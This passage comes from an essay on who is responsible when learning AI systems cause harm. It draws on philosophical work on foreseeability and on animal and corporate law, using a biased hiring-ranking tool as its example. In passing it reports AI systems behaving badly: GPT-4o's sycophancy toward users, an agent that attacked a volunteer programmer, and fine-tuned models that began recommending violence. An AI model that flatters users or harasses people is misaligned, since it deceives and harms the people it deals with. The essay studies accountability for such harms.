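In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) doubts that people foresee enough for tracing to work. His best-known case is Jeff, who at 15 deliberately makes himself rude because he thinks it will attract girls. Years later, as a manager, Jeff lays off long-serving employees in a callous way. Vargas expects us to think that Jeff is to blame, that his rudeness is now beyond his control, and that no 15-year-old could have foreseen the layoffs. If all three claims are true, we must give up tracing, relax the requirement of knowledge, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose, which would support Matthias's position.

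Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether Jeff could have foreseen the outcome depends on how precisely we describe it. He could have foreseen that the character he was acquiring would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think this is enough, even though he could not have foreseen firing those employees on that day in that manner. In the same way, the firm could have foreseen that a tool trained on recruiters' corrections would pick up their prejudices, even though it could not have foreseen that the tool would rank one particular woman near the bottom three times.

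With many copies of a system in use, the kind of harm can be almost certain even when each instance is a surprise. Suppose a developer sells 10,000 units of a learning machine, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of learning a harmful habit. Then

expected cases per year = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If the units learn independently, the chance of a year with no cases is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. In most years there will be between 4 and 17. The developer cannot predict which units will go wrong, but it can expect about ten cases a year. At this rate, a customer who owns one unit would wait a thousand years, on average, for a case, so she, unlike the developer, could honestly say that she never expected it.

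The calculation changes if all the units learn together from a shared update, as copies of Cursor's model do. The expected number of failures is still ten a year, but in the extreme case 10,000 failures happen at once, about once in a thousand years. The developer could then infer very little from a long run without trouble.

Matthias anticipated the appeal to statistics and rejected it, writing that there is no guarantee against errors even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance. He is right that an average doesn't settle who is to blame for one wait on the 34th floor. If a developer has done everything reasonable to lower the rate, has warned its customers, and sells a machine whose benefits justify the remaining cases, it is hard to blame it for any one of the ten cases. But the forecast gave the developer a reason to look for the habit, warn people, and keep a way to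 recall units. A developer that did none of this can't excuse itself by saying the behavior was unexpected. The argument is weakest where it relies on the figure of 0.1%, because nobody knows that rate for a new kind of system until somebody has monitored many units in use.

Miller's *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance* gives a better answer. In Miller's example, Jon throws his little brother's chocolate bar into the next garden, where a dog eats it and dies. Jon knows that the dog lives there and that dogs are sensitive to chocolate, so he could have foreseen the result, but he did not put the two facts together. Miller argues that a person can do everything he should to find out about dangers and still miss one he could have foreseen. If blameless ignorance is an excuse, such a person is not to blame, and tracing would require that he actually foresaw this kind of harm, not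 just that he could have.

Miller's rule would excuse a developer that had looked carefully and still never thought of the harm, but not one that preferred not to look. In another of Miller's cases, a nurse offers Dr Adams a patient's records. He declines them, knowing that records often list allergies, and prescribes a medicine to which the patient is fatally allergic. A firm is in much the same position if it knows recruiters can be biased and decides not to compare its figures for men and women.

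### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias noticed only one of four responsibility gaps, the culpability gap. Each gap has its own causes and so needs its own remedy.

| Gap | How AI can cause it | A remedy for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | The people involved could not predict or prevent the harm | Give one manager enough knowledge and authority to stop the update |
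| Moral accountability | The people who use a system cannot explain its results | Teach recruiters what the tool learns from them |
| Public accountability | Officials rely on private contractors whose work citizens cannot examine | If a public employment office buys the tool, make disclosure a term of the contract |
| Active responsibility | Designers and managers do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation | Make the monthly comparison of men and women part of somebody's job |

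They warn against expecting one remedy to close all four gaps. Software that explained each ranking afterwards would not have let anyone prevent it. A compensation fund might pay the woman who complained without anyone having to tell her what went wrong. Their proposal, "meaningful human control", requires that the people and machines together respond to the relevant human reasons. It also requires that at least one person involved in design or use understands the system's limits and can take the blame for what it does.

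Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke answer that such distinctions may make the problem harder to solve, because after a wrong we first want to know whom to blame. Matthias could also accept the other gaps and still maintain that his own exists. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable. They also doubt that meaningful human control is possible over systems that reprogram themselves in ways that may not follow anyone's reasons. For those systems, at least, the right choice may be not to use them, the option Matthias dismissed as unrealistic.

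### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has created a gap in responsibility. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can adapt to new machines. On his view, we can ask the people behind a system for their reasons, and we can correct a machine's bad habits somewhat as we correct a person's. This fairly describes what OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. But correcting the ranking tool helps only later applicants, and the tool cannot apologise to the woman it has already ranked near the bottom. Somebody also has to correct the tool, which brings responsibility back to the firm and the chain.

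Other critics accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms, but they don't find this new or alarming. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who compare learning machines to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that we can accept the same of a learning machine if its makers have reduced the risk as far as technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps because a machine can spare people from choices in which every option is wrong, though ranking applicants for a warehouse job is hardly such a choice.

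Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply to the bridge comparison that what counts as reasonable care is in dispute for systems that learn, whereas engineers, regulators and courts broadly agree on what it involves in building a bridge. They also object to letting engineers set the acceptable level of risk, and point out that courts have become less willing to let medical opinion alone decide what counts as negligence by doctors. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke add that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible for any wrong she commits.

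Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of this disagreement to older disputes about responsibility. That seems right, because Matthias and his critics largely agree about what learning machines do but disagree about how much control and knowledge a person needs before we may blame her. No experiment on a machine will settle that question. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that none of the proposed solutions to the moral gap has won a consensus.

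### Answering for harm without fault

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. They are answerable if they caused the harm or helped to cause it, and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability and takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would find the driver callous if he shrugged it off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that he owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time.

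Kiener says developers and users have a duty to guard against harms such as discrimination by hiring algorithms. The firm and the chain both helped to cause the unfair rankings, so by his test both owe the rejected women an answer, and neither owes less because the other is involved. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and Dan fits tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash that follows, but each of them is fully answerable for it.

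There is then too much responsibility rather than too little. Demanding an answer from everyone who contributed is impractical, and picking out a few people is arbitrary. Kiener suggests that somebody can solve this by volunteering to take responsibility, so that others can fairly hold her answerable. OpenAI did something like this when it wrote that interpreting users' feedback was its responsibility.

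One objection is that answering for a harm is not the same as being to blame for it, so Matthias's gap remains. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harm they helped to cause, it is unclear what blame would add, except where the answers revealed a fault. But blame might give people a reason to take care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can regularly escape blame will put less effort into preventing harm. If a firm could always reply that it had done its best, having to answer would soon put little pressure on it.

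Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would instead assign responsibility before the machine starts. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, because it cannot recognise other people's rights or accept punishment. Its user can only lend it her own right to act, so she remains responsible for whatever it does. They expect this rule to make users careful and indirectly push manufacturers towards safer machines. The rule gives a quick answer, but in the shop chain case it would make the chain solely responsible, even though the chain cannot see how the firm's software turns a correction into new weights.

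### Harms that nobody could have expected

These replies do not rule out every excuse. Miller borrows a case from the philosopher Holly Smith about a secretary whose boss asks her to list the office staff's blood types for his daughter's school project. She reads a spy novel instead. That morning a colleague has an accident and bleeds to death because the paramedics do not know his blood type. The secretary is to blame for ignoring the request, but not for the death, because nobody could have foreseen that consequence.

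Ignorance of a kind of harm excuses developers only until someone discovers it and makes it known. Before Betley and colleagues published their results in 2025, a customer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code had little reason to expect it to start recommending violence. A customer who does the same now has a much weaker excuse.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns AI agents that attack computer systems, also separates foreseeable harms from emergent ones. It describes two ways of assigning responsibility for them. One bases blame on what a tool's makers could reasonably have foreseen and prevented during development. The other, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed, holds everyone who helped cause the outcome fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Floridi's approach leaves no gap in responsibility, but like Kiener's,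 it has the difficulty of making a great many people responsible.

*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) points out that the developer of a general-purpose AI system is less able to foresee specific harms, and that an agent's actions grow out of a long history with its user. But a system with a million uses is also more likely than a specialised one to cause some harm, just as a failure is more likely among 10,000 units than in one, so its developer can more easily foresee that some harm will occur.

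### Many hands and no way to look inside

Long before AI, philosophers worried about the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems to have contributed enough to be blamed. The recruiters, the firm and the shop chain can each blame the others.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends Matthias's argument to AI agents on the grounds that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over them. An agent's action may combine a developer's standing instructions, a user's request, text the model has written and messages from other agents. But complete control is too strict a condition for responsibility, since no employer has it over her staff and no driver has it over the traffic. The hard cases are those in which every party took reasonable care over its own part but the combination still caused harm.

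Other recent work describes how responsibility can become hard to assign. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) observes that people may treat a system as a collaborator and defer to its judgment, which makes it harder to tell whose decision a bad outcome was. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) uses the term "proxy gap" for cases where an agent represents a person but acts partly on its own, so that she does not fully know or control what it does in her name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents with no identifiable owner. For example, people might keep relying on an AI to settle a certain kind of dispute after its owner has gone. If it then changes for the worse, there may be nobody left to correct it or answer for it.

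An operator may also be unable to find out what its system has learned. The chain has no access to the weights and would not know what to look for in them. But it can count how many men and women the tool recommends, so it has no excuse for missing a pattern as plain as this one. It has a better excuse for missing faults that show up only inside the model, or only in a comparison with the released version if the firm alone keeps a copy. Blaming the chain for those faults would make it what *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* calls a "moral crumple zone", a party that takes the blame for a failure it had little power to prevent.

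Matthias's own account of manuals supports the same conclusion. A manufacturer passes responsibility to the operator by telling her how the machine will behave. If the firm cannot tell the chain what the tool will be like in two years, it has not fully handed over control, and the chain has not fully taken on the responsibility. The firm still designs the update, holds the model and can run tests, so it makes more sense to say that the firm keeps much of the responsibility than to conclude, as Matthias does, that nobody has it.

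### When the original operator could go free

The authors differ over what would free an original operator from blame, and over what it would still owe.

| Author | The original operator is not to blame if | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | It could not predict or control what the machine did | Responsibility for selling the machine without proper warning |
| Fischer and Tognazzini | Harm of this kind was not reasonably foreseeable when it last had a free choice | Responsibility for the choice itself |
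| Miller | It did not foresee this kind of harm and was not to blame for its ignorance | Blame for any separate wrong, such as the secretary's |
| Porter | It was not negligent and the purpose justified the risk | The harm is still attributable to it |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | It could not reasonably have predicted or avoided the harm | Duties to explain and to prevent further harm |
| Kiener | Its answers reveal no fault | A duty to answer to the people harmed |

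Nearly all of these conditions depend on when we apply them. Matthias asks what the maker could predict at release, but a firm that can still monitor, correct and withdraw a system makes a new choice each time it lets the system carry on. The firm sent the shop chain 24 updates. It may have had a good excuse for the first, when it had no results to examine. By the twelfth, the women's rate had fallen from 38 to about 32 in every 100, and each further update was a decision to continue a process whose effects the firm could have measured. Arguing that the tool taught itself would not help the firm, and California now bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence of this kind.

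The excuse becomes much stronger once the firm can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw the tool, but it also depends heavily on how the firm lost those powers. Dan had no control over his car when he hit the pedestrian, but we blame him partly for giving up that control by drinking. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download has likewise chosen to make recall impossible. It may have had good reasons, such as letting outsiders study the model, and by Porter's test those reasons may justify the risk. But it cannot excuse harms of a kind it could foresee when it published by saying that recall is impossible.

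Transferring the powers to someone else is different from giving them up. Suppose the chain buys the software outright and has its own engineers take over the monthly updates. If the firm gives them the released version, its test results and a plain warning that the tool can pick up recruiters' prejudices, the chain is competent to control the tool and knows the danger. The firm can then fairly decline to answer for what the tool learns afterwards, but not for a fault that was already there or that it concealed. If the chain has no engineers and no idea what to check, the firm has given up its control without passing it to anyone who can use it.

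The firm might also lose its powers against its will, for instance if a thief copies the tool, or if the chain locks the firm out and keeps retraining the tool alone. The firm would then be to blame for later harm only if it had been careless about security or had known of a danger and kept quiet. Courts have had to draw the same distinction for the keepers of escaped animals.

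## What the law of animals shows about control, escape and transfer

A dog that learns to bite postmen is still the same dog, but its keeper's legal position may have changed. In many legal systems, she is strictly liable once she knows that it bites. Lawyers have dealt for over two thousand years with property that learns, moves about and cannot be sued. Their rules depend mostly on who had the animal, what that person knew, and whether anyone else has since taken it over, and rarely on how much the animal has changed.

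### Why lawyers compare AI systems with animals

Roman law let people claim compensation for damage by four-footed animals as early as the Twelve Tables, a code from the fifth century BC. Justinian's *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), a translation of a sixth-century collection of legal writings, preserves the jurist Ulpian's view that an animal cannot commit a legal wrong because it lacks reason. The claim was therefore against its owner. People sometimes put animals on trial in later centuries, a history the robot ethicist Kate Darling discussed with WIRED, but modern courts again hold the owner responsible.

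AI systems have much the same legal position as animals. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) compares them with dogs, which can injure people but are legally objects, and notes that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for the damage it causes. In *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, Keating writes that a chain of responsibility can include self-driving cars but cannot end with them.

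Dogs also learn from the people around them, often things that nobody meant to teach, and even a good trainer cannot predict everything they will do. *Are robots like animals* (2019), by the philosopher John Danaher on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of a horse that breaks loose from its owner and runs wild through a farmers' market. No trainer can control a horse at every moment, but legal systems commonly make the owner pay, either under strict liability or for carelessness. Matthias took unpredictability as a reason to excuse the makers of learning machines, whereas under animal law it is often a reason to make somebody pay. The two positions are compatible if Matthias is speaking only of blame, since a keeper can owe money without having done anything wrong.

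Scholars who want to extend these rules to machines disagree about how strict the rules should be. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domestic animal is. In 2010, Kelley and colleagues added that dangerous robots might need to be banned or restricted, as dangerous dogs are. *Sit, Stay, Drive* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2013) argues instead for strict liability for the owners of self-driving cars, because dogs and computers are both property that can act independently. It contends that strict liability would be fair and would not discourage people from buying the cars.

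These rules are useful here as a worked-out way to divide responsibility between people who controlled the same thing at different times. They would not directly decide the job applicant's case, because animal law developed to deal with bites, trampled crops and dead sheep, and being unfairly ranked near the bottom of a list is a different kind of harm.

### What the keeper knew

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* divides animals into two classes. A dangerous species is one that people do not commonly domesticate in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or whose damage is likely to be severe if they do cause any. The keeper of such an animal is liable for damage from the start, whatever she knew about it. The keeper of any other animal is strictly liable only if three conditions hold:

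1. The damage was of a kind the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe.
2. This was due to a characteristic that animals of the species do not normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew of the characteristic.

American law is similar. *Lions & Lionesses, Tigers & Tigresses, Bears & Other Animals* (Levin and Spak, 1983) quotes the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law. Under the Restatement, a person who possesses a wild animal is liable for harm from its dangerous tendencies even if she took the utmost care. This strict liability applies to a domestic animal only if she knows, or has reason to know, of a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for its class. LawShelf's *Injury Inflicted by Animals* explains that the "one free bite" rule, as this is popularly known, protects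 a dog's owner from strict liability if the dog has never bitten anyone before. A careless owner can still be liable for negligence.

Whether an animal counts as wild depends on its species, not on how that particular animal has behaved. A New Jersey opinion on animallaw.info quotes a leading textbook: "No member of such a species, however domesticated, can ever be regarded as safe". Under the Restatement, an animal is domestic if local people customarily use its kind in their service, so an elephant is wild in England but domestic in Burma. Levin and Spak find this test unsatisfactory because someone could argue that a tiger used to advertise cars is also in human service.

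The ranking tool is a domestic animal under the test of custom, since most large employers use something like it. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, is harder to place because people had little experience of such agents. Custom is a poor guide to danger in either case. The English definition is better because it also depends on how severe the damage is likely to be. A program that can break into hospital networks would belong with dangerous animals such as tigers however many companies used it, but a program that only recommends music would not, even if it were as new as MJ Rathbun.

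If the ranking tool is like a domestic animal, the chain would become strictly liable for its tendency to mark women down when it learned of that tendency, much as a dog's keeper may after the dog's first bite. Under the English Act, a keeper also counts as knowing what an employee in charge of the animal knew, so the chain's directors could not claim ignorance if the manager who ran the tool had seen the figures. But if nobody ever looked, the Act's knowledge requirement might never be met. The American phrase "has reason to know" leaves less room for deliberate ignorance, because the chain had two years of results in its files and the firm knew how its update worked.

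If every tool that retrains on recruiters' corrections tends to pick up their prejudices, that tendency is normal for its class. The American rule on domestic animals then doesn't cover it, and the danger escapes strict liability because it is so common. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a Washington appeal court opinion by Siddoway, a man hurt by a ram argued that its owner should be strictly liable because rams are more dangerous than other sheep. The Restatement (Third) treats livestock as generally safe, but suggests that courts might in future consider whether one sex of a species is unusually dangerous. A court could likewise distinguish ranking tools that retrain on live feedback from those with fixed weights.

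English law deals with the difficulty differently, because its second condition covers traits that are normal only in particular circumstances. *Animals*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, discusses the leading case, *Mirvahedy v Henley*. Something terrified a group of horses, which broke out of their field and caused a crash on a main road. The House of Lords held the keepers liable even though any horse may bolt if it is frightened enough, because horses do not normally behave like that. By the same reasoning, it would not help the chain to show that any such tool becomes unfair when biased people correct it.

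Even strict liability extends only to harm that comes from the dangerous trait. In *Byram v. Main*, a Maine court considered a collision with an animal that had strayed onto a highway, and cited the Restatement's example of a tame bear that escapes and falls asleep on the road. If a careful driver runs into the bear in the dark, its keeper is not strictly liable, because lying in the road is not the trait that makes bears dangerous. Similarly, knowing that the ranking tool is unfair to women would not make the chain strictly liable if the tool crashed and lost a hundred applications.

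*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes a new law for AI agents based on the Animals Act. The user would be the agent's keeper, and would be strictly liable if they knew of the danger and lost control of the agent. The paper acknowledges that a user could hardly know in advance about random, sporadic misbehaviour. But the Act requires knowledge only for animals that don't belong to a dangerous species. If a legislature classed some kinds of agent as dangerous, their keepers would be liable even for a first incident. The main difficulty would be deciding which kinds to include.

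### Escape

Ulpian held that if a bear escaped and did damage, nobody could sue its former owner, because his ownership ended when it got away. Anyone who killed the bear could keep the carcass. According to *The Institutes of Justinian* (2004), a wild animal regains its natural liberty when its owner has lost sight of it, or can still see it but would find it hard to pursue. Animals that habitually come and go, such as pigeons, belong to their owner until they lose the habit of returning.

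This rule is sensible for deciding who may keep a deer but strange for deciding who pays for an injury, because an owner can avoid liability if his bear gets away quickly. Roman magistrates partly fixed this with an edict against keeping bears, lions and certain other animals near a public road. An owner who broke the edict had to pay if somebody got hurt.

Modern courts are slower to find that an animal has regained its liberty. In *Kesler v. Jones* (Idaho, 1931, on Midpage), a fox named Eva escaped from her pen, and someone killed her a short distance away while her owners were looking for her. They had recaptured her after an earlier escape. The court decided that she still belonged to them.

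Losing ownership of an escaped wild animal no longer ends liability for it. In a commentary quoted by the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2024), the law professors Angela Fernandez and Justin Marceau explain that the captor generally remains liable for the damage the animal does but may lose ownership, especially if it joins an existing wild population. They were writing about rhesus macaques in South Carolina. The species comes from Asia, but a colony has lived on an island in the state for more than forty years, so an escaped macaque could have a wild population to join.

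Liability after escape has a limit. Under the Restatement (Second), the possessor's strict liability ends when a wild animal native to the area has escaped and returned to its natural state. legalblog.ie's *Liability for Animals* describes a similar presumption in Irish law, that liability lasts until the animal has returned to the wild. A plausible reason is that a fox living among other foxes adds almost nothing to the danger neighbours already faced, while a lion loose in Idaho adds a great deal, however long it has been free.

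The same reason gives a possible test for AI models whose weights anyone can download. The developer is rather like the fox's keeper if its model can do nothing harmful that older free models could not already do, and more like the lion's keeper if the model gives people a new way to do serious harm. In the second case, having many copies in circulation does not excuse the developer. The comparison is too favourable to the developer in one respect, because Eva's owners did not open the pen, whereas a developer publishes its weights on purpose.

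The shop chain's ranking tool has not escaped in any useful sense, because the firm can stop sending updates and the chain can switch it off. Theft of the model would be a closer parallel to an animal's escape, but the firm would still have its own copy and might not notice the theft for months, whereas a keeper can see that a cage is empty. A duty to act promptly after an escape would therefore do little good unless the firm also had to watch for unauthorised copying.

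### Abandonment

Under section 6 of the Animals Act, a person is a keeper if she owns an animal or has it in her possession. If she gives up both, she remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. The *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*, which deals with licences for keeping such animals, has the same rule for anyone who had the animal in her possession. Scottish law has a comparable rule that expressly covers escaped and abandoned animals. A man who abandons his dog in a wood therefore remains answerable for it. He stops being answerable if he gives the dog to a neighbour, who then becomes its keeper.

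The rule would work well for AI agents whose operators lose interest in them. An operator who stopped reading an agent's reports, or forgot the password to its server, would remain its keeper. So the agents without an identifiable owner that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* presents as a problem would still have someone responsible for them, the last person who had control. But a claimant has to find that person, and MJ Rathbun's operator remained anonymous even after coming forward. The rule is of little use if nobody knows who the last keeper was, so agents would need something that identifies their keeper, like the address on a dog's collar.

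Under the Act, someone who takes in an animal to stop it causing damage, or to return it to its owner, does not become its keeper just by doing so. A similar rule for AI would let a security researcher isolate a runaway agent without becoming liable for everything it did next.

Owning the place where an animal lives does not by itself make someone its keeper either. Courts had established this before the case described in DWF's *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024), in which a woman said that the defendants had frightened her horses by driving a small tractor and roller through the corner of a paddock. While she was leading the horses out, one reared and kicked her in the face. DWF, which represented the defendants, persuaded a court to strike out her claim under the Animals Act because the defendants were not the horse's keepers, and she appealed. By analogy, a company that only rents out the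 computers on which an agent runs would not be the agent's keeper, though it could still be liable for its own carelessness.

An animal can have two keepers at once, because either ownership or possession is enough to make someone a keeper. This rule fits the ranking tool better than one that allows only a single keeper. If the firm licenses the tool and keeps the rights in the software, it resembles an owner, and the chain has possession in the sense that it runs the tool every day, so both would be keepers. If the chain bought the software outright and took over the updates, the firm would no longer be a keeper.

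### Transfer

When a keeper sells a dog, the buyer becomes liable for any later bites, and the seller remains liable for bites before the sale. In Roman law, by contrast, the claim followed the animal, so the injured person sued its current owner, even if someone else had owned it when it caused the damage. Under this system, called noxal liability, the owner could either pay for the damage or hand over the animal. If the animal died before the parties had joined issue in court, the claim was lost. An owner who falsely denied that the animal was his had to pay in full and could no longer surrender the animal instead.

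Suppose the chain sold its warehouses and the only copy of the ranking tool to a rival. Under the Roman rule, a woman whom the tool had ranked unfairly before the sale would claim against the rival. She would not have to find out who had been running the tool at the time, and the rival would have a strong reason to test it before buying.

Of the four rules, only this one would make the question of who pays depend on the tool's identity. If a claim follows the thing that did the damage, a court must be able to tell whether the tool in the rival's office is that thing. This is easy with an ox, but if the rival had received a copy while the chain kept another, the claim could follow either one, and there would be no obvious reason to prefer one over the other. Surrender would also lose its point, because the chain could hand over the tool and keep using an identical one. And a rule that cancels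 the claim when the animal dies would create an incentive to delete the software, which would also destroy most of the evidence.

Roman lawyers also considered people who influenced an animal they didn't own. If someone struck a horse and it kicked out in pain, that person was liable for the kick. But someone who was kicked after merely patting a horse could claim against its owner. On Microsoft's account, the users who made a coordinated attack on its chatbot Tay were like the person who struck the horse. The shop chain's recruiters are much closer to the person who patted it, because they were correcting rankings, as the firm had designed the tool to allow.

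Levin and Spak found that neither the common law nor the statutes of their day generally made sellers liable for injuries by the animals they sold. They thought this was wrong, partly because the trade was growing. Buyers of exotic animals often know little about them, whereas a dealer should know a good deal. One Florida dealer had advertised tigers that could come into the buyer's home and watch television, and had said that leopards make nice pets. Levin and Spak wanted everyone in the chain of sale, from supplier to pet shop, to be liable along with the owner. They argued that selling lions or venomous snakes could count as an abnormally dangerous activity, for which American law already imposed strict liability.

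An Alaska Legislature file on the liability of zoos includes a case in which a court held a zoo strictly liable after a reindeer gored a man sent to collect one that the zoo had sold. The contract of sale did not end the zoo's responsibility for an animal still in its pen. The firm would be in much the same position if it sold its software to the chain but kept running it on its own servers.

| Rule | How it works for animals | How it would work for the ranking tool |
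|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Strict liability from the start for wild animals, and after the keeper knows of the danger for tame ones | It would begin when the chain or the firm knew that the tool marked women down, or in the US had reason to know |
| Escape | The keeper usually remains liable, at least until the animal returns to the wild | It would not apply while the firm or the chain can stop the tool, but might apply to a stolen copy |
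| Abandonment | The last keeper remains liable until someone else takes over | The chain could not free itself by leaving the tool running unattended |
| Transfer | The new keeper is liable for later harm, and in Roman law for earlier harm too | The rival would answer for its own rankings, and under the Roman rule for the chain's as well |

### Where the comparison fails

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio agree that makers and owners should be liable for robots but reject the comparison with animals. They argue that an owner can only train an animal, which nature has produced, while people make every part of a robot. They say that humans completely understand the hardware and have written the software, and that even a robot that learns depends on its designers and trainers. They would treat robots as manufactured products that are somewhat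 unpredictable. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly objects that a dog has dispositions before anyone intervenes, whereas a machine's behaviour is the direct result of engineering.

Danaher finds the line between natural and artificial unhelpful. People have bred domestic animals for many generations. Robot makers work in teams and rely on hardware and software built by others, so no one fully understands the finished robot. Knowledge alone does not make someone responsible either. Biologists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody holds them responsible for what the worms do.

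He is right that the makers of learning systems don't fully understand them. But the objection still identifies a serious weakness in animal law as a model for AI, because animal law puts most of the responsibility on the keeper and very little on the breeder or seller. Nobody designed the dog's appetite for postmen, whereas the firm did design the monthly update. A court that applied the rules on dogs mechanically could make the chain pay for everything and let the firm go, even though the firm knew more about the danger. The argument of Levin and Spak for making sellers liable is much stronger for a seller who has also built the animal. (Product liability law, which deals with manufacturers, fills part of this gap.)

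Software also allows far more control after the sale than an animal does. A breeder cannot quickly improve a puppy's temperament from a distance. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, using electrodes he had put in its brain, but Danaher argues that requiring something similar for dogs would be cruel and that animals deserve some freedom from human control. This is no reason to forbid remote control of a ranking tool unless AI systems have a comparable moral claim, which Danaher does not rule out. A firm that can correct the tool remotely is more like a keeper with an animal on a very long lead than a breeder who has sold a puppy. It would be odd to give the firm the breeder's freedom from liability while it keeps that control.

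Another reason the first-bite rule fits AI systems badly is that copies of a program may be identical. One dog's bite is weak evidence about other dogs, so it makes sense to judge each keeper by what she knows of her own dog. If 10,000 employers ran the same version of the ranking tool and each had one free bite, as many as 10,000 applicants could suffer the same harm before every employer became strictly liable. The developer should get at most one free bite for the whole version, and a report from any customer should count as notice to the developer.

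The right response is less clear when each copy learns separately. A complaint about the shop chain's tool is not evidence against the hotel group's copy, which has not changed since release. But the firm does learn from the complaint that its monthly update can teach a tool to be unfair, and it can warn every customer the same day. Darling told WIRED that comparing robots to animals does not mean she thinks they are the same, and perhaps they differ most in how easily such a warning can be spread. A developer usually has a list of its customers, while a dog's keeper cannot warn the keepers of all the dogs that might learn the same habit.

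## What organisations show about identity and answerability

A dog's keeper is usually a human, who remains the same person however much the dog changes. The software firm and the shop chain are companies, and a company can change as thoroughly as the ranking tool did. In two years the chain might get new owners, new directors, a new hiring policy and mostly new staff, but it would still owe its old debts, and the woman who complained could still sue it.

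### How a company outlives its parts

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its shareholders are legally separate from it, so its debts stay with it when they sell their shares. Criminal guilt stays with it too. In the United States a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, and Diamantis explains in *Successor Identity* why later changes do not remove the guilt. New shareholders make no difference because the company is separate from them. New managers make no difference because courts recognise no exception for crimes by people who have since left. Stricter internal controls may persuade a prosecutor to be lenient, but they are not a defence.

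American courts once held that dissolving a company ended its criminal liability, comparing dissolution to a human death. Statutes have largely overridden that rule. In Delaware, a dissolved company can still be sued for at least three years, and when two companies merge, the resulting company takes on the debts and duties of both. If a company splits in two, Diamantis expects that both halves would remain liable for its earlier crimes. The copying cases that trouble philosophers are much less of a problem in company law, because a prosecutor can pursue both halves without deciding which is the original.

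These rules exist for practical reasons. Without them, nobody would lend a company money for twenty years, because it could cancel the loan by replacing its directors, and a company that had polluted a river could avoid the bill by changing its name. Continuity also helps people harmed by misconduct when nobody knows which member of staff was to blame. As Arbel and colleagues note, the company can still be responsible.

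For the ranking tool, the firm's continuity is what matters. The tool owns nothing, so ruling that it was still the same tool would not by itself compensate anyone. The firm has money and has been the same legal person since before the tool's release. It cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that the engineers who designed the monthly update have all left.

### A group with aims of its own

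Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* that an organised group, such as a company, can be an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and aims for how they should be, and can act on those aims in light of its beliefs. A company qualifies if its procedures give it reasonably consistent beliefs and aims, and its members act on them.

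A vote can show why a group's view is sometimes more than the sum of its members' views. Suppose three directors of the shop chain agree to keep the monthly update only if it both saves money and treats applicants fairly.

| | Does it save money? | Is it fair? | Should we keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

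Although each director is consistent, the majority accepts both reasons for keeping the update and refuses to keep it. To avoid contradicting itself, the board needs a rule, such as voting only on the two reasons and accepting whatever follows. Under this rule, it would keep an update that two of its three directors think it should drop. Only the directors took part in the decision, yet it is hard to describe it as anything but the company's. An aim written into the company's procedures can likewise outlast everyone who first shared it.

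An AI agent made up of several models, stored notes and standing instructions might have aims in the same modest sense, and keep them while its operator replaces the parts. But List and Pettit's account is mainly about when a group acts as a single agent. Diamantis observes that theories of this kind explain when a wrong counts as a company's, but not whether the company in court today is the one that committed it.

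### When somebody buys the business

Suppose the software firm sells the ranking tool's weights, its code and its customer contracts to another company, which renames the tool and retrains it. An applicant whom the tool ranked unfairly before the sale then asks for compensation. If the buyer had bought the firm's shares, the firm would still exist and still owe whatever it owed. But the buyer bought only assets, and under the ordinary American rule the debts stay with the seller. This is fair enough while the seller still has the money from the sale, but the applicant gets nothing if the seller has paid that money out to its shareholders and closed.

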